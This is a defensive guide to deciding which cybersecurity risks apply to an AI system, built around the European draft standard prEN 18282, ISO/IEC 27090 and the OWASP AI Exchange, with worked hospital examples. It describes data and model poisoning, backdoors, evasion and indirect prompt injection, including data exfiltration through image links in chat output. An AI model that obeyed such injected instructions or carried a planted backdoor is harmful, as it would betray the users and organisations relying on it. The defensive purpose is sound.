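# How to determine which cybersecurity risks apply to an AI system in its context of use

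## What it means for a cybersecurity risk to apply to an AI system

AI systems face several kinds of attack that ordinary software does not. An attacker can add false examples to a model's training data, hide instructions in a document that the model will later read, or query the model until its answers reveal something about the data it was trained on. Security specialists have compiled long lists of these attacks. Very few systems are at risk from every attack listed, because the risk depends on who can access the system, what data it holds, who trained the model and what actions its output triggers. An organisation that wants to protect an AI system therefore first has to work out which attacks apply to it.

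Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and lets outside clinics query it. Anyone who can send enough well-chosen questions may be able to piece together a patient's diagnosis from the replies, which would be a grave breach of confidence. If a company trains a model only on statutes and encyclopaedia articles, the same technique may work equally well, but the attacker gets only text that was already on the web. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a free online guide with more than 170 contributing security specialists, concludes that an organisation whose training data is not sensitive does not need to defend against the theft of that data through a model's answers. The guide acknowledges that this sounds obvious, but reports many cases of protections against threats that made no difference.

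Public data can include sensitive information, such as a leaked customer list or someone's medical history, and a model trained on a web crawl that contains it can reproduce it. Even a company that trains only on public data therefore has to know what that data contains before it dismisses the risk of an attack that extracts training data.

### Assets, vulnerabilities, threats and risks

An AI-specific asset is something of value that exists because the system uses AI, such as training data, model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns input into output), system prompts (standing instructions that the system adds to every input) and the documents that a system retrieves to help the model answer. A vulnerability is a weakness in the model, its configuration or its surroundings that an attacker could use. The hospital's model has one if it has memorised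 individual records and reveals traces of them in its replies. A threat is a way in which an attacker could harm an asset, such as by sending the hospital's model questions designed to bring out those traces. A cybersecurity risk combines how likely a successful attack is with how much harm it would do.

The risk needs the asset, the vulnerability and the threat together. Take away the asset, by training on harmless text, and a successful attack costs nobody anything. Take away the vulnerability, by training the model in such a way that no single patient leaves a trace in it, and the questions bring back nothing of use. The threat disappears too if the only people able to query the model are doctors who already have lawful access to the same records, since they would learn nothing new. (Whether an outsider could steal a doctor's account is another matter, and a good reason to record who can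 really reach a system and not just who should.)

When all three are present, there is some risk, but it can still be too small to act on. A risk is relevant if the attack is possible in this system and the harm would matter in this use. The hospital meets both conditions, but the company with the statutes meets only the first, because an attack there would do little or no harm.

Which risks apply to an AI system depends partly on whose harm counts, and the leading European document on the subject, *prEN 18282*, contains two definitions of risk that differ on this point. It is a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and for electrotechnical matters. One definition, taken from the EU AI Act, combines the probability of harm with its severity, whoever suffers it. The other, for "cybersecurity risk for AI systems", is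 adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. It covers loss or disruption from an incident, and a note ties this to "harm to an organization". A hospital that counted only its own losses would record a fine and bad publicity for the leaked diagnosis, but nothing for the patient. The wider definition is safer to work with, because the draft's introduction lists damage to health, safety and fundamental rights among the possible results of an attack.

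### The main attacks on AI systems

Some attacks corrupt the model itself. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wishes. The OWASP AI Exchange describes a two-step version in which an intruder plants samples in the training database and, after the developer has trained a model on them, sends the input that triggers the corrupted behaviour. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model's weights, its architecture, the training process or a ready-made component, often leaving a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a chosen input triggers. An organisation that does not train models can still receive a poisoned one from a supplier.

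Other attacks work through the model's input and leave the model itself unchanged. Evasion means crafting an input that makes the model err, often by making a change too small for a person to notice or care about. For example, a spammer might add a few innocent words to get a message past a filter. Prompt injection instead puts instructions in the input, and it works against models that take instructions in ordinary language. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a job applicant's CV, so the person using the system may have no part in the attack. The consequences are more serious when the model can also take actions, such as sending messages or changing records.

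"Stealing training data" can refer to at least three kinds of attack on confidentiality. In the simplest, the model repeats sensitive material in its output. In model inversion, the attacker sends many queries, adjusting each in light of the last reply, until the answers allow a reconstruction of the training data. In membership inference, the attacker learns whether a given person's record was in the training data. This is often harmless, but if the data consists of records of convicted and suspected criminals, as in the OWASP guide's example, membership reveals that the person is one of them. OWASP rates inversion and membership inference as "typically low to zero risks" for generative AI, and is more concerned about models repeating sensitive text. The hospital's exposure therefore depends partly on what sort of model it has built.

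Model theft means copying a model, either by taking its files or by querying it many times and training an imitation on the answers. An input leak exposes what users send to the system. This risk matters when an outside company runs the model, because the model has to process its input in clear text and the operator may log it. Resource exhaustion means using the system so heavily that it fails for other users or runs up a large bill. OWASP advises every organisation to guard against resource exhaustion, whatever the system.

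The names of risks vary somewhat between sources. CEN-CENELEC extends "data poisoning" to cover data that a system consults while in operation, such as retrieved documents. OWASP lists this separately as "augmentation data manipulation", where augmentation data means anything the system itself adds to a model's input, such as retrieved text, stored memory or a system prompt. Two teams could therefore file the same weakness in the same chatbot under different headings.

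Attackers can also combine attacks, so it is risky to rule out attacks one at a time. If evasion is a relevant risk for a fraud-detection model, for example, then model theft is too, because a fraudster with a copy can test transactions on it unnoticed until some pattern gets through, then use that pattern against the live system. An organisation that considered theft alone might dismiss it because the model is cheap and a competitor would gain little from it.

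### Conventional cybersecurity still applies

An AI system is also a software system, with servers, passwords, networks and databases that attackers can target in the usual ways. The OWASP AI Exchange divides AI security into threats to AI-specific assets, which its guide covers, and threats to all other assets, which older guidance already covers. The second part is usually called conventional cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC also leaves it outside the scope of prEN 18282 but insists that conventional cybersecurity requirements still apply.

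On OWASP's account the asset decides which side of the line a threat falls on. The method of attack does not, and neither does the remedy. If an intruder uses a stolen password to copy the hospital's training records, the asset is AI-specific, the break-in is ordinary burglary by computer, and the best protection is probably encryption and better access control. Many of the controls for AI-specific threats turn out to be like this, particularly for organisations that do not train their own models. (A control, in this field, is any technical or organisational action that lowers a risk.)

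Some attacks involve both the AI model and the conventional software around it. CEN-CENELEC's definitions include the model deserialization attack, in which someone hides malicious code in a model file and the code runs when a computer loads the file. OWASP's contributors list an attack in which a model's text output contains a script that a visitor's browser then executes. Security engineers have known both techniques for decades in other software, and the only new element is that a model file or a model's output carries the code. If one team assesses only the AI part of a system and another assesses only the IT part, each can assume that the other has dealt with these attacks.

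Mistakes that no attacker provoked fall outside cybersecurity. For example, a model that invents a court case because it is unreliable has a quality problem, possibly a dangerous one. However, CEN-CENELEC defines a "model flaw" as a deficiency in a model's design, configuration or implementation that exists whether or not anyone attacks. Such a flaw counts as a vulnerability in a cybersecurity assessment because an attacker could exploit it.

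### Why the law refers to circumstances

Many European organisations will be legally required to judge which risks apply to their AI systems. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples including software that sorts job applicants' CVs, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Most of the technical requirements fall on the provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority, has lighter duties. An organisation that builds a high-risk system and runs it for its own purposes is both provider and deployer.

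Article 15(5) of the Act, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". They must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

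Under this wording, a provider does not have to install every known defence, but it needs a reason based on the system and its use to leave one out, and it can only have such a reason after an assessment. The five named items are also not a complete checklist. They do not name prompt injection, which OWASP's contributors regard as the key threat in most systems where a model can take actions. The general requirement at the start of the paragraph still covers it, because an injected instruction is a plain case of an outsider altering a system's outputs.

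Article 15(5) does not specify how to establish the relevant circumstances. The Act leaves that kind of detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a system that complies with such a standard is presumed to conform with the corresponding legal requirements once a reference to the standard is published in the Official Journal of the EU. Authorities then have to show that the system falls short. A provider may still prove compliance in another way, but without the presumption of conformity.

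### The order of work in prEN 18282

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, one of which is cybersecurity, and prEN 18282 is the draft written to meet that part of the request. ("EN" stands for European standard, and "pr" marks a draft.) CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021, and one of its working groups wrote the draft. The standards bodies sell the full text, from 149.80 euros in the catalogue of the German institute, DIN (2026). A free sample contains the introduction, the scope, most of the definitions and the contents list, so the order of work is public but the detailed requirements are not.

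| Clause of prEN 18282 | Subject | Headings under it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cybersecurity framework | How threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate; required outcomes; documentation |
| 6 | Relevant circumstances | Scope and operational context; assets; operating and deployment circumstances |
| 7 | AI-specific vulnerabilities | Identification process; scope; link to threats and measures |
| 8 | Relevant threats | Identification process; scope; link to vulnerabilities and measures |
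| 9 | Relevant risks | Relevance of risks; acceptance and linkage to risk control measures |
| 10 | Measures | Data poisoning; model poisoning; evasion; confidentiality attacks; model flaws; generative AI |
| 11 | Verification and testing | Life cycle triggers; types of test; acceptance criteria |
| 12 | Documentation | Circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and testing, instructions for use |

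Clauses 6 to 9 set out how to decide which risks apply. An organisation starts with what the system is for and what it contains, looks for weaknesses, asks who could exploit them and how, and only then decides which of the resulting risks are relevant and which it can accept. The clause on vulnerabilities comes before the one on threats, but each has a heading that links it to the other, and in practice people will move back and forth between the two steps. A newly noticed threat, for example, is a reason to look again for the weakness it would exploit. Annex D, on AI-specific assets, is normative, so it forms part of the requirements, while Annex A, which gives examples of circumstances, threats and vulnerabilities, is only guidance.

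CEN-CENELEC defines environment as the "sum of all structural and long-term factors (physical, digital, organizational)" that influence a system's cybersecurity. It defines circumstances as a "specific situational, short-term, internal and external condition" of the system within that environment that makes a risk possible or shapes it. The hospital's network, its record system and its rules about who may hold an account are part of the environment. A two-week period in which a contractor has access to the training data while the hospital moves its servers is a circumstance. An assessment that describes only the environment will overlook temporary conditions like this.

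Yet the document does not keep to this narrow definition. Clause 6, on determining relevant circumstances, has headings for operational context and assets, which are mostly lasting. The introduction also counts system scale and the real-world environment as circumstances. Article 15(5) itself uses "circumstances" without limiting it to the short term. So the narrow definition is best understood as a reminder to include passing conditions as well as permanent ones.

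The CEN-CENELEC draft also uses "control" more narrowly than most other guidance, which uses the word for any protective action. The draft's general term is "measure", and it reserves "control" for measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack.

According to its introduction, prEN 18282 offers methods for identifying circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and is not meant to set up a separate risk management system. The provider is to feed the results into the risk management process for the AI system as a whole, which is the subject of a companion draft, prEN 18228. This matters in practice because a defence against evasion may make a medical model less accurate for ordinary patients, and a security team working alone could not weigh the added security against the lost accuracy. The draft also states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, so an assessment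 under the standard will always end with some risk that somebody has accepted.

prEN 18282 was written for high-risk AI systems but may also be used for others. For example, a firm with an ordinary customer-service chatbot could follow the same steps in the same order, even though it has no legal duty to do so.

### ISO/IEC 27090 and the OWASP AI Exchange

The European draft standard is about circumstances, so its readers also need an account of the attacks, and two other documents give fuller ones. The first is ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026. According to the scope statement from ISO/IEC (2026), it informs organisations of every type and size about the consequences of AI-specific threats throughout a system's life, and about how to detect and mitigate them. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, each with about a page on the attack, its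 possible consequences and the available countermeasures. An annex maps the attacks to assets and life-cycle stages. This mapping is perhaps the most useful part for someone working through Clauses 6 to 8 of the European draft, because they can start from an asset the organisation has identified and find the attacks that could reach it.

The standard concentrates on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and, according to IsecT's commentary, largely disregards accidents and insiders. Leaving accidents to other standards is defensible, but leaving out insiders is harder to justify, because an employee with write access to the training data is about as well placed as anyone to poison it. The European texts refer to "third parties", which could encourage the same omission. An assessment should consider insiders, as OWASP's contributors do when they ask about the disgruntled employee.

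The OWASP AI Exchange gives the most practical detail. It describes threats and more than 50 controls, and offers a series of questions for deciding which threats apply to a given system. It is free of copyright and its contributors revise it continually, but it has no legal standing of its own.

These three documents share many of their sources. The OWASP AI Exchange reports contributing 70 pages each to prEN 18282 and ISO/IEC 27090. Its founder, Rob van der Veer, works on both and is an elected co-editor on the European side. CEN-CENELEC took its definitions of data poisoning and model theft, with small changes, from a draft of the ISO/IEC standard. An organisation can therefore move between the three documents without having to translate many terms. But their agreement is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete, because an attack that the common contributors overlooked would probably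 be missing from all three.

### The legal position at the end of 2026

The standards are late, as CEN and CENELEC missed both the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and its later one of August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, in its version of 21 October 2026, this delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, until 2 December 2027. The rules for AI embedded in products that other EU safety laws already regulate now apply from 2 August 2028. Article 15(5) binds providers of high-risk systems from those dates.

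prEN 18282 went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment, on 7 May 2026. In Germany the public could comment until 15 July. The catalogue record from June gives 12 January 2027 as the planned date of publication. The Parliament's timeline of October still places every harmonised standard for the Act under development except one, EN 18286 on quality management. prEN 18282 is thus a draft, and its own title page warns readers that it may change without notice and that they must not refer to it as a European Standard.

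A formal vote normally follows the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional decision that allows the two bodies to skip that vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If they do so for prEN 18282, oddities such as the narrow definition of circumstances could remain in the published text. EN 18286 did go to a vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards' *EN 18286* record.

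That standard is also the only guide to how long the remaining steps take. Its enquiry ended on 22 January 2026 (Adam Leon Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*), and the Commission announced the reference in the Official Journal almost nine months later, on 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). The same interval from mid-July 2026 would put prEN 18282 in the Official Journal around April 2027, about eight months before the first high-risk duties begin. A forecast based on one precedent is weak, and the process is also under outside scrutiny. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in developing these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

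Following prEN 18282 gives a provider no presumption of conformity until its reference is published in the Official Journal. ISO/IEC 27090 gives none either, because it is international guidance and not a harmonised standard under the Act. A provider preparing now can use both documents to organise the work, but has to be ready to justify the result against the text of Article 15(5).

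## Recording the system's context, assets and deployment circumstances

Work under prEN 18282 begins with a description of the system. It is best to finish a first version before consulting a catalogue of attacks, because a team that starts from the catalogue will look for the parts of the system that the listed attacks mention and may never notice the others. Later steps also depend on this description. If the hospital dismisses an attack because only registered clinics can query its model, someone must be able to look up whether that is true, who checked it and when.

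As a first pass, the OWASP AI Exchange suggests that the team draw how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, list what each step involves (models, data, prompts, retrieval sources, tools and infrastructure), and assign an owner or supplier to each item. The drawing needs to show instructions separately because a document that engineers regard purely as data can also contain instructions, as in indirect prompt injection.

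### Questions to answer before considering threats

The answers should be specific enough for someone outside the project to check.

- What is the system for, and how might people misuse it? The purpose determines who would gain from a wrong output. In an example from the OWASP AI Exchange, a patient has no reason to deceive a model that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph, unless the diagnosis could support a claim for compensation against a restaurant. The same model used to assess such claims would need a different assessment.
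- Who can supply input? This includes everyone whose text, images or files reach the model, whether or not they have an account. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, studied a small firm's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. A customer can put text in front of that model just by attaching a file.
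- Where does the data come from? "Public web data" is too vague an answer. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can replace what is there. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies in the US, the UK and New Zealand puts the cost of an effective attack of this kind at as little as 60 dollars for one dataset. The record should name the source, the version and the date of download, and state who could have changed the data before then.
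- Who trained each model, and who runs it? The answer separates what the organisation can examine itself from what it has to find out from a supplier.
- Where does the model run? *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on large language models, gives reverse engineering as an attack that affects only models on users' own devices. Models on a server are open to attackers who start long-running tasks to slow the service for everyone else.
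- What can the system read, and with whose permissions? A company search assistant may run under an account that can open every file, even though the employee asking the question can open only some of them.
- What can the output set in motion? The OWASP AI Exchange's examples range from adding a database entry to closing a watertight door on a ship. The team should also note whether a person approves each action and whether any action can send data outside the organisation.
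- Who sees the output? A lawyer who checks every draft letter can catch an error that a customer would simply believe. The audience also matters for confidentiality, and the guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends in general giving a system's output the same classification as its input.
- Who suffers if the system is wrong, leaks data or stops working? The answer should include people who never use the system, such as the hospital's patients. It should also include the organisation. The OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* warns that laws on AI are mostly about harm to individuals and society, and that the EU AI Act does not deal with the protection of company secrets.

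The question about outgoing data is easy to answer wrongly. The OWASP AI Exchange argues that indirect prompt injection remains theoretical if a company worries only about leaks and its system cannot send data to an attacker. That argument is sound, but a system can send data out without any email function. If a chat window displays images, for example, an attacker may get the model to write a link to an image on the attacker's server, with confidential text in the address. The user's browser then sends the text to that server when it loads the image. The entry "The assistant cannot send messages" would be true of this system, but it would lead the team to conclude wrongly that indirect prompt injection cannot cause a leak.

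A short-term circumstance, such as a contractor's temporary access or a pilot with a few friendly users, belongs in the record with an end date and the name of the person who will check that it has ended. Version numbers belong there too, because a new model, prompt, retrieval source, tool or threshold can invalidate earlier test results, as the OWASP AI Exchange points out. Without version numbers, nobody can tell which version of the system was tested.

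### Three ways of obtaining a model

The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes three delivery models, according to whether the organisation uses a hosted model, runs a model from elsewhere on its own infrastructure, or trains or adapts one itself.

The supplier of a hosted model operates both the model and the servers it runs on. The customer cannot inspect the weights or monitor the servers, so it has to ask the supplier for much of what it needs to assess the risks. It needs to know where the model runs, since a "private instance" may be a private connection to a shared model. It also needs to know what the supplier logs, who monitors the logs and how long the supplier keeps them. A court can override a promise of short retention, as when a US court once required OpenAI to keep logs for litigation. Many customers worry most that the supplier will train on their input, but OWASP's contributors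 consider this rare. They also advise comparing the supplier's data protection with what the customer could achieve itself, since the supplier's may be better.

The customer of a hosted model still has much to assess, because it writes the application and the prompts, chooses which documents to retrieve, and decides what the model's output may trigger and who has access. Most of the questions in the list above are about these choices, and a supplier cannot answer them.

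An organisation that downloads a model and runs it in-house avoids sending its input to a model supplier, but has to check that the file is the one the developer published. It also has to check that the developer is trustworthy, because a backdoor placed during training comes with the file. An intruder on the organisation's servers could copy or alter the weights. The organisation is also responsible for patching and isolating the system and providing enough capacity to run it.

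If an organisation trains or adapts a model, the record also has to cover the training data, the training process, the evaluation and the decision to release. Ordinary software developers usually avoid working with real customer data, but people who train models often need it, so an intruder may find it in their workspace. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore counts both the data and the resulting model parameters as assets of the development environment. If the organisation fine-tunes a hosted model, which means training a supplier's model further on its own examples, it shares these responsibilities with the supplier, and the record has to state where the training examples go and who can access the adapted model.

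Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods for finding threats to a small firm's email system. One of the methods treats the model as a main point of attack, and the firm's developers rated it lower than the other two for finding threats relevant to their system. The researchers suggest this was because the firm uses a supplier's language models rather than developing its own.

NIST, the US standards agency, classifies systems by use instead. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project to prepare sets of security controls for particular uses, lists an assistant based on a language model, a predictive model, a single agent, several agents working together, and the work of AI developers. (An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so readers may find the project under either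 name.) Recording both classifications is useful because a hosted chatbot and a hosted agent that can make payments have the same delivery model, but a successful attack on the agent could do far more harm.

### Why the record is kept per component

A single product can combine all three delivery models, so the OWASP AI Exchange advises recording responsibilities for each component. Suppose the hospital expands its service for outside clinics. Its own model suggests diagnoses, a downloaded model finds the relevant passages in clinical guidelines, and a supplier's language model writes the reply.

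| Component | Who trained it | Who runs it | What the hospital has to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis model | The hospital, on its patients' records | The hospital | The records, the training process, the finished weights and who can query the model |
| Guideline search model | An outside developer | The hospital | Where the file came from, whether anyone altered it and who can change it on the server |
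| Language model | A supplier | The supplier | Which patient details the requests contain, how long the supplier keeps them and what instructions the hospital adds |

If the hospital labelled the whole product "hosted", it could overlook its own training records, while the label "in-house" would hide that patient details leave the building. The connections between components also need entries, because a list of components alone would not show how data flows between them. The diagnosis model never leaves the hospital, but its output goes into the request to the language model, so a suspected diagnosis reaches the supplier on every query.

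### Building the asset inventory

The inventory starts from the drawing. The OWASP AI Exchange's list of AI-specific assets is a good check on whether anything is missing:

- training, validation and test data, including data from outside sources
- the model itself, including any model from an outside source
- hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose for the training process
- documentation of the model and of the experiments that led to it
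- the model's input and output
- the model's intended behaviour
- augmentation data, such as retrieved documents and system prompts

Intended behaviour belongs on the list of assets, although it is not a file, because an evasion attack damages only what the model does and leaves every file intact. Documentation is also easily overlooked, but a competitor or an attacker can learn a good deal about a model from notes on failed experiments.

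*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists further assets, including experiment-tracking databases, monitoring dashboards, audit logs and the records of human preferences that developers use to refine language models. It also assigns each asset to phases of the life cycle, which is useful because one asset may exist in several places. Model weights, for example, are stored on a training machine, then in a release package and then on a live server, and different people can access each copy.

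A provider that follows prEN 18282 also has to compare its inventory with the draft's normative Annex D. If the inventory has columns for assets and life-cycle stages, the team can later look up the matching attacks in Annex A of *ISO/IEC 27090*.

The asset record for a system that retrieves documents needs several entries, though teams often write only "knowledge base". The documents are one asset, and the search index built from them is another. The OWASP AI Exchange explains that someone with write access to the index can change what the system retrieves without changing any documents. Many indexes also store embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. An attacker who can read them may be able to reconstruct the original text without querying the model. Deleting a confidential document does not necessarily delete its embeddings or the system's cached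 answers. The index also rarely enforces the access rules of the system the documents came from.

For each asset, the team then asks what would follow if someone disclosed it, if someone altered it, and if it became unavailable. In the hospital's case, part of the result might look like this:

| Asset | Disclosed | Altered | Unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records used for training | Serious breach of confidence | The next model learns false patterns | Retraining stops, but the service continues |
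| Weights of the diagnosis model | An attacker can study a copy and may recover traces of records | Clinics receive wrong suggestions | The service stops |
| System prompt | Little harm, unless it contains a secret | Every reply may change | Replies may lose their safety instructions |
| Clinical guidelines | No harm, as they are public | Dangerous advice appears to have a reliable source | The language model may answer from its training alone |
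| Clinics' questions and the logs of them | Patients' details leak | Investigators follow a false trail | Staff cannot reconstruct an incident |

At this stage the team is recording consequences and does not yet need to know how an attacker could cause them, so entries should stay even when the team cannot think of an attack. The guidelines show why the team needs to ask all three questions about each asset. An organisation that thinks of security mainly as secrecy would leave the guidelines out because they are public, but altered guidelines could injure a patient.

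#### Exposure-restricted data

For the disclosure column, CEN-CENELEC has its own term, "exposure-restricted data", defined as "data that represent an unacceptable risk when exposed to unauthorized parties". The definition depends on the consequences of exposure, so it can include data that no privacy law protects, such as a fraud-detection threshold or a system prompt that describes how a company negotiates prices. It can also exclude data that sound sensitive but are already public.

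The definition depends on whether a risk is unacceptable, which an organisation cannot know until it sets its acceptance criteria later in the process, so the label can only be provisional at this point. It seems sensible to apply the label whenever disclosure might cause real harm, and to give a written reason if it is later removed. Leaving the label off and adding it later is riskier, since nobody is likely to return to data that the inventory lists as harmless. The term also covers only exposure, so the inventory needs a separate note for data, like the guidelines, that anyone may read but few people should be able to change.

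### An asset-centred method and its test

Threat modelling is the practice of working out from a system's design how someone could attack it. von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, presented a method that starts from the assets, with a free tool called ThreatFinderAI to support it. They tried it at a legal advisory firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The method has seven steps:

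1. Define the objective. The firm chose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the property to protect.
2. Draw the architecture with the tool's symbols, 72 of which stand for AI-specific assets. The drawing contained two cloud platforms and an outside service that supplied case files.
3. Extract the assets from the drawing. The tool found ten and displayed the four that were relevant to confidentiality, namely customer information, case files, prompts and replies.
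4. Look up possible threats to those assets in published catalogues, including the OWASP AI Exchange. The tool suggested six threats to the customer information.
5. Discard the threats that do not fit. The firm would not train a model on customer data, which left three.
6. Choose controls, such as removing names before a prompt goes to the model.
7. Estimate the remaining losses, with a simulation of the kind described in the section on likelihood and harm.

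The case also shows the danger of excluding assets too early. The firm set the case files aside at the third step because they came from someone else and were not directly critical to it. Yet one of the two risks remaining at the end was that copyrighted text from the files would slip into a letter and cause a legal dispute, at an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 Swiss francs each time. Case files are also text from outside the firm that enters a prompt, so they could carry hidden instructions. The firm would probably have kept the files in the assessment if it had considered the consequences of disclosure, alteration and loss for every asset before choosing a key one.

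von der Assen and colleagues also tested the method on the design of a platform for sharing clinical data. Four experts first drew up a threat model by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people then worked on the same design with the tool. None of them reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, and only two had practical experience with AI. Four of the seven identified all the relevant threats: the two data scientists, a software graduate and, to the researchers' surprise, a pharmacist. On a standard usability questionnaire with a maximum of 100, the scores ranged from 45 to 85 and averaged about 62.

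This result is encouraging for a small test, but the test's design limits what it shows. The tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had found, so participants had to recognise relevant threats rather than think of them. No comparison group worked without the tool. Participants also received a description of the platform, whereas a real team has to find out for itself what its system contains, and that may well be the harder part.

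Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues later compared ThreatFinderAI with two other methods on the small firm's email system, which has 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. They checked the results against OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Seven of the firm's developers rated ThreatFinderAI highest on every measure, although they judged it from a report without using it. None of the methods found any threat from the software supply chain, leaked system prompts or giving a model too much freedom to act. ThreatFinderAI missed the prompt leaks even though it has symbols for prompts, so including an asset in a drawing does not guarantee that a tool will find every threat to it. The study covered only one system, but it gives good reason to treat such a tool as a way to start discussion and to keep the inventory independent of it.

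### Newer inventories for agents

Much of the work since 2024 has been on the inventory, particularly for agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions. This work builds on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets a buyer check for known weaknesses. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "agent bill of materials" that adds model weights, fine-tuning data, system prompts, the initial content of the agent's memory and the servers that connect it to outside tools. For an open model, the inventory can include a digital fingerprint of the weights, which reveals any later change. Customers of a closed model cannot compute this fingerprint, so the proposal relies on a certificate from the supplier. The proposal is still a concept, and no tool implements it.

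A list of parts also leaves out what the system may do with them. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) gives the example of an agent that imports a browser library. An ordinary inventory lists the import but does not show whether the agent may send an email without approval, change a code repository or pass work to another agent. The paper therefore proposes recording this delegated authority next to the components. The US draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), likewise includes models, keys, agents and data with "their integrations and permissions" in its inventory, as quoted in Covington's *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence* (2025). The comment period has closed, but NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still lists the draft as under review.

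Automatic tools do not yet produce this kind of record reliably. *AgentFlow* (2026) compares several tools. One generated 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, but no prompts, agents or memory stores. Another found 971 components, including prompts, but none of the links between them. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing tool, so it may somewhat understate how well the other tools perform. Still, a long automatic inventory can be incomplete, and someone who knows the system has to add the connections and permissions.

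### Common errors and how to notice them

The most common error is probably to describe the model instead of the system. The record then contains the model's name, its test scores and the supplier's safety report, but little about documents, tools or accounts. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that security findings about a model do not automatically apply to the application around it. To check for this error, a team can imagine replacing the model with a competitor's. Most lines of a good record would stay the same, because the users, data, permissions and possible victims would not change.

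Another error is to copy the context from the supplier's documents. The copied text usually reads well, but it is recognisable because it would fit any other customer equally well, with no details about specific users, internal systems or people who could be harmed. There is often little to copy. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 inventories generated from models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and found that intended use and technical limitations were often missing or poorly covered. Commercial suppliers may document their products better, but even an excellent supplier does not know who will read the output in a particular hospital.

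Teams also leave system prompts and retrieved data out of the inventory, perhaps because these are not part of any software package and may have no obvious owner. A team can easily find these omissions by capturing one complete input as it reaches the model and tracing every passage to an inventory entry. The input may contain the user's question, standing instructions, three paragraphs from a shared drive and a note that the system stored last week. Any passage without an entry is a missing asset, and the team should find out who can change it. Repeating this with several kinds of request is worthwhile because a system may retrieve from different sources for each.

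The last error is to leave whole systems out of the inventory. Staff use AI tools that nobody has approved, often because they are free and better than what the employer provides, and an inventory that starts from approved projects will miss them. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends surveying current AI use as an early step. People are unlikely to answer honestly if they expect punishment, so the survey should explain that it is meant to find out what they need. Network logs, expense claims and lists of browser extensions can reveal tools that the survey misses, and procurement staff can ask existing suppliers whether they have added AI features to software the organisation already uses. Banning a tool once it is found may only lead staff to hide their use again. The OWASP AI Exchange considers the best solution to be a good approved alternative, together with a clear explanation of the risks.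 The alternative then needs its own context record.

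## Finding the weaknesses an attacker could use

Once a team has recorded what its system contains and who can access it, it can look for vulnerabilities, which Clause 7 of prEN 18282 covers. Sorting them by origin helps, because a weakness's origin largely determines how to find it and whether anyone can remove it. Some weaknesses are inherent to a type of model, and an organisation that wants to use that type has to design the rest of the system to compensate for them. Others come from how the organisation set up the system, so it can usually correct them itself. Weaknesses can also come with a supplier's model or software and stay hidden unless somebody checks what was supplied.

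The CEN-CENELEC draft distinguishes a "model flaw", which lies in the model itself, from an "operational vulnerability", which is a weakness in the surroundings, configuration or use of the whole system. Both definitions mention configuration, and in the draft the term is broad enough to include system prompts and the settings that link a model to other software. A careless system prompt therefore fits both definitions, and the team can record it once, with the name of the person who can change it.

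### Weaknesses that come with the model type

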